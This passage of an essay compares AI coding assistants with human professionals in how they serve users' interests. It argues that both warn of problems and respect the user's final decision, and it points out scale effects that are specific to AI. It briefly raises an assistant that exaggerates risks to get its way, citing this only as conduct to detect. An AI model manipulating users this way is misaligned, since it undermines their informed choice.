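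Anthropic's constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch an assistant that exaggerates a risk to get its way, but not one that sincerely uses alarming wording every time. Users therefore also need to hear the plain facts behind a warning.

### What we expect of human professionals

Human professionals don't meet the standard that the strong claim sets. In the study by Dai and colleagues, people who took the assistant's place failed to identify the product the user had in mind about half the time, even though they could exchange up to 15 messages. They were online participants rather than trained shop assistants, but their task was also much easier than finding out what is good for someone.

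Clients expect an accountant or an architect to be competent, ask sensible questions, warn them about serious problems and respect their final decision, but not to know what is truly good for them. A contractor who clearly explains what is wrong with a kitchen plan and then builds it anyway has done the job properly, but one who notices that a wall is holding up the house and says nothing has not done so. The difference is whether the client could make an informed choice, and the contractor doesn't need a complete account of her interests to give her one.

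A coding assistant can meet this standard without deciding what is ultimately best for its user. For an invoice export, it needs to find the requirements already in the project, ask about or show her the choices that only she can make, and mention the bank details. If she wants to learn Trio, she can say so, or the assistant can ask once and remember the answer. It needs a deeper understanding of her interests only if it makes lasting decisions that she will never review.

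The comparison has limits, which Anthropic's constitution acknowledges by asking Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position and then adjust for the differences. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or remember earlier conversations, whereas an accountant may have known a client for years. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. An accountant with an odd idea of what is good for people affects a few dozen clients, who can find another accountant, but a popular assistant with the same idea would nudge millions of developers in the same direction, and many of them would have formed their preferences with its help.
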